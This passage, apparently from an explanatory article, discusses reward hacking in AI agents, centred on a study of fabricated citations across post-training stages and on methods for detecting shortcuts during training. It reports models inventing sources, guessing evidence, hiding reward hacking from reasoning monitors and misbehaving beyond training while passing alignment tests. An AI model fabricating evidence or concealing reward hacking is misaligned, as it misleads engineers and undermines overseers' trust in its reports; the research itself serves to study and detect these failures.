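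Outsiders can also plant misleading records, so a grader shouldn't assume that a record is true just because the agent didn't write it.

### Fake citations and the demand for sources

The preregistered study *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) gave twelve open models 900 questions about US federal case law, academic research and medicine, under four prompts. A third of the questions concerned well-known sources, a third concerned obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct source. The models came from three families, each represented by a base model and versions from three later stages of post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Software looked up each citation in databases, and a model with web search reviewed those the software couldn't confirm.

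On the obscure questions, the share of answers with at least one invented citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% at the final training stage. Most of the rise came in the first stage, when models learn by imitating examples, without any reward. The rise was not steepest on the obscure questions, although Naboulsi had predicted it would be because models have the most reason to invent sources there.

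The prompt had a clearer effect. Asking for at least two citations raised the fabrication rate in post-trained models from 34% to 74%. A prompt that asked for a similarly long answer without mentioning sources raised it only to about 45%, so length doesn't explain the whole increase. In base models, asking for citations lowered the rate from 9% to under 1%, largely because they mostly stopped citing anything. When Naboulsi added three more models, the rise in post-trained models was almost unchanged, but the new base model, unlike the earlier ones, invented more when asked for sources.

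Naboulsi also trained a simple program to choose between answers using only surface features of their citations. It chose the post-trained answer over the base answer in 86% of pairs. This preference nearly disappeared when both answers had the same number of citations, so the program was mostly rewarding quantity. A reward that counts evidence without looking it up would also favor answers that cite more.

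Naboulsi answers "possibly, but not proven" to the question of whether fake citations are reward hacking. Models invent citations much more often after post-training, but the study never changed the reward during training, so it can't show that the reward is the cause. Models that have learned to follow instructions might invent sources because the prompt asks for them. The measured rates are also rough. One person labeled all the citations used to validate the reviewing model, and about a fifth of those the model called fabricated turned out to be real.

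A diagnosis report's template may similarly require three pieces of evidence, which is another reason to let an agent leave a field as "unknown". In Naboulsi's study, a prompt that said uncertainty was better than a wrong citation cut the share of answers with any citation from 68% to 32%.

### Whether intent matters

Suppose two agents submit identical reports of the out-of-memory kill that never happened. One mistook a line from another service for evidence of it, and the other learned in training that a third piece of evidence raises the score. The grader should give both reports the same score, because either one would waste an hour of an engineer's time and training would reinforce both in the same way.

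Scoring an agent's intent could make cheating harder to detect, because a judge would have to infer intent from the agent's written reasoning. Earlier research cited in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* found that models trained against monitors of their reasoning can learn to hide evidence of reward hacking. An agent can also exploit the checks without planning to cheat. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that when only the final answer counts, guessing an answer and then checking it always beats giving up. Training would then favor guessing whether or not the model represents it as cheating.

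Researchers need to know what caused a bad report to fix the training. *AgentOmnia* (2026) audits suspicious high-scoring runs and separates real reward hacking from judge failures, environment errors and overly permissive rubrics. If an agent quotes a stale record because its log tool returned old data, the tool needs fixing, and a larger penalty would only punish the agent for trusting it.

Researchers can look for exploitation by comparing versions of a model during training, rather than inferring intent from a single report. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends finding an early version in which the shortcut is rare, a period when its use rises sharply, and later versions that still earn reward for it. Comparing only the first and last versions can show that a shortcut exists but not when it began. The method worked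 mainly on shortcuts with recognizable wording or structure, so it may miss subtler ones, such as a slow drift toward quoting real but uninformative telemetry lines.

Designers can also plant an opportunity to cheat in a test environment. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) does this in text games so that a program can detect when a model takes the opportunity. A telemetry version of such a test could include a configuration change that none of the agent's tools can return. An agent that cited the change would have guessed it, although the citation alone wouldn't show whether the agent meant to deceive.

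The distinction may also matter outside the training tasks. Naboulsi describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues trained a model on 80 environments they knew were open to reward hacking. The model went on to misbehave far beyond those environments, but it scored as well as before on many standard alignment tests.
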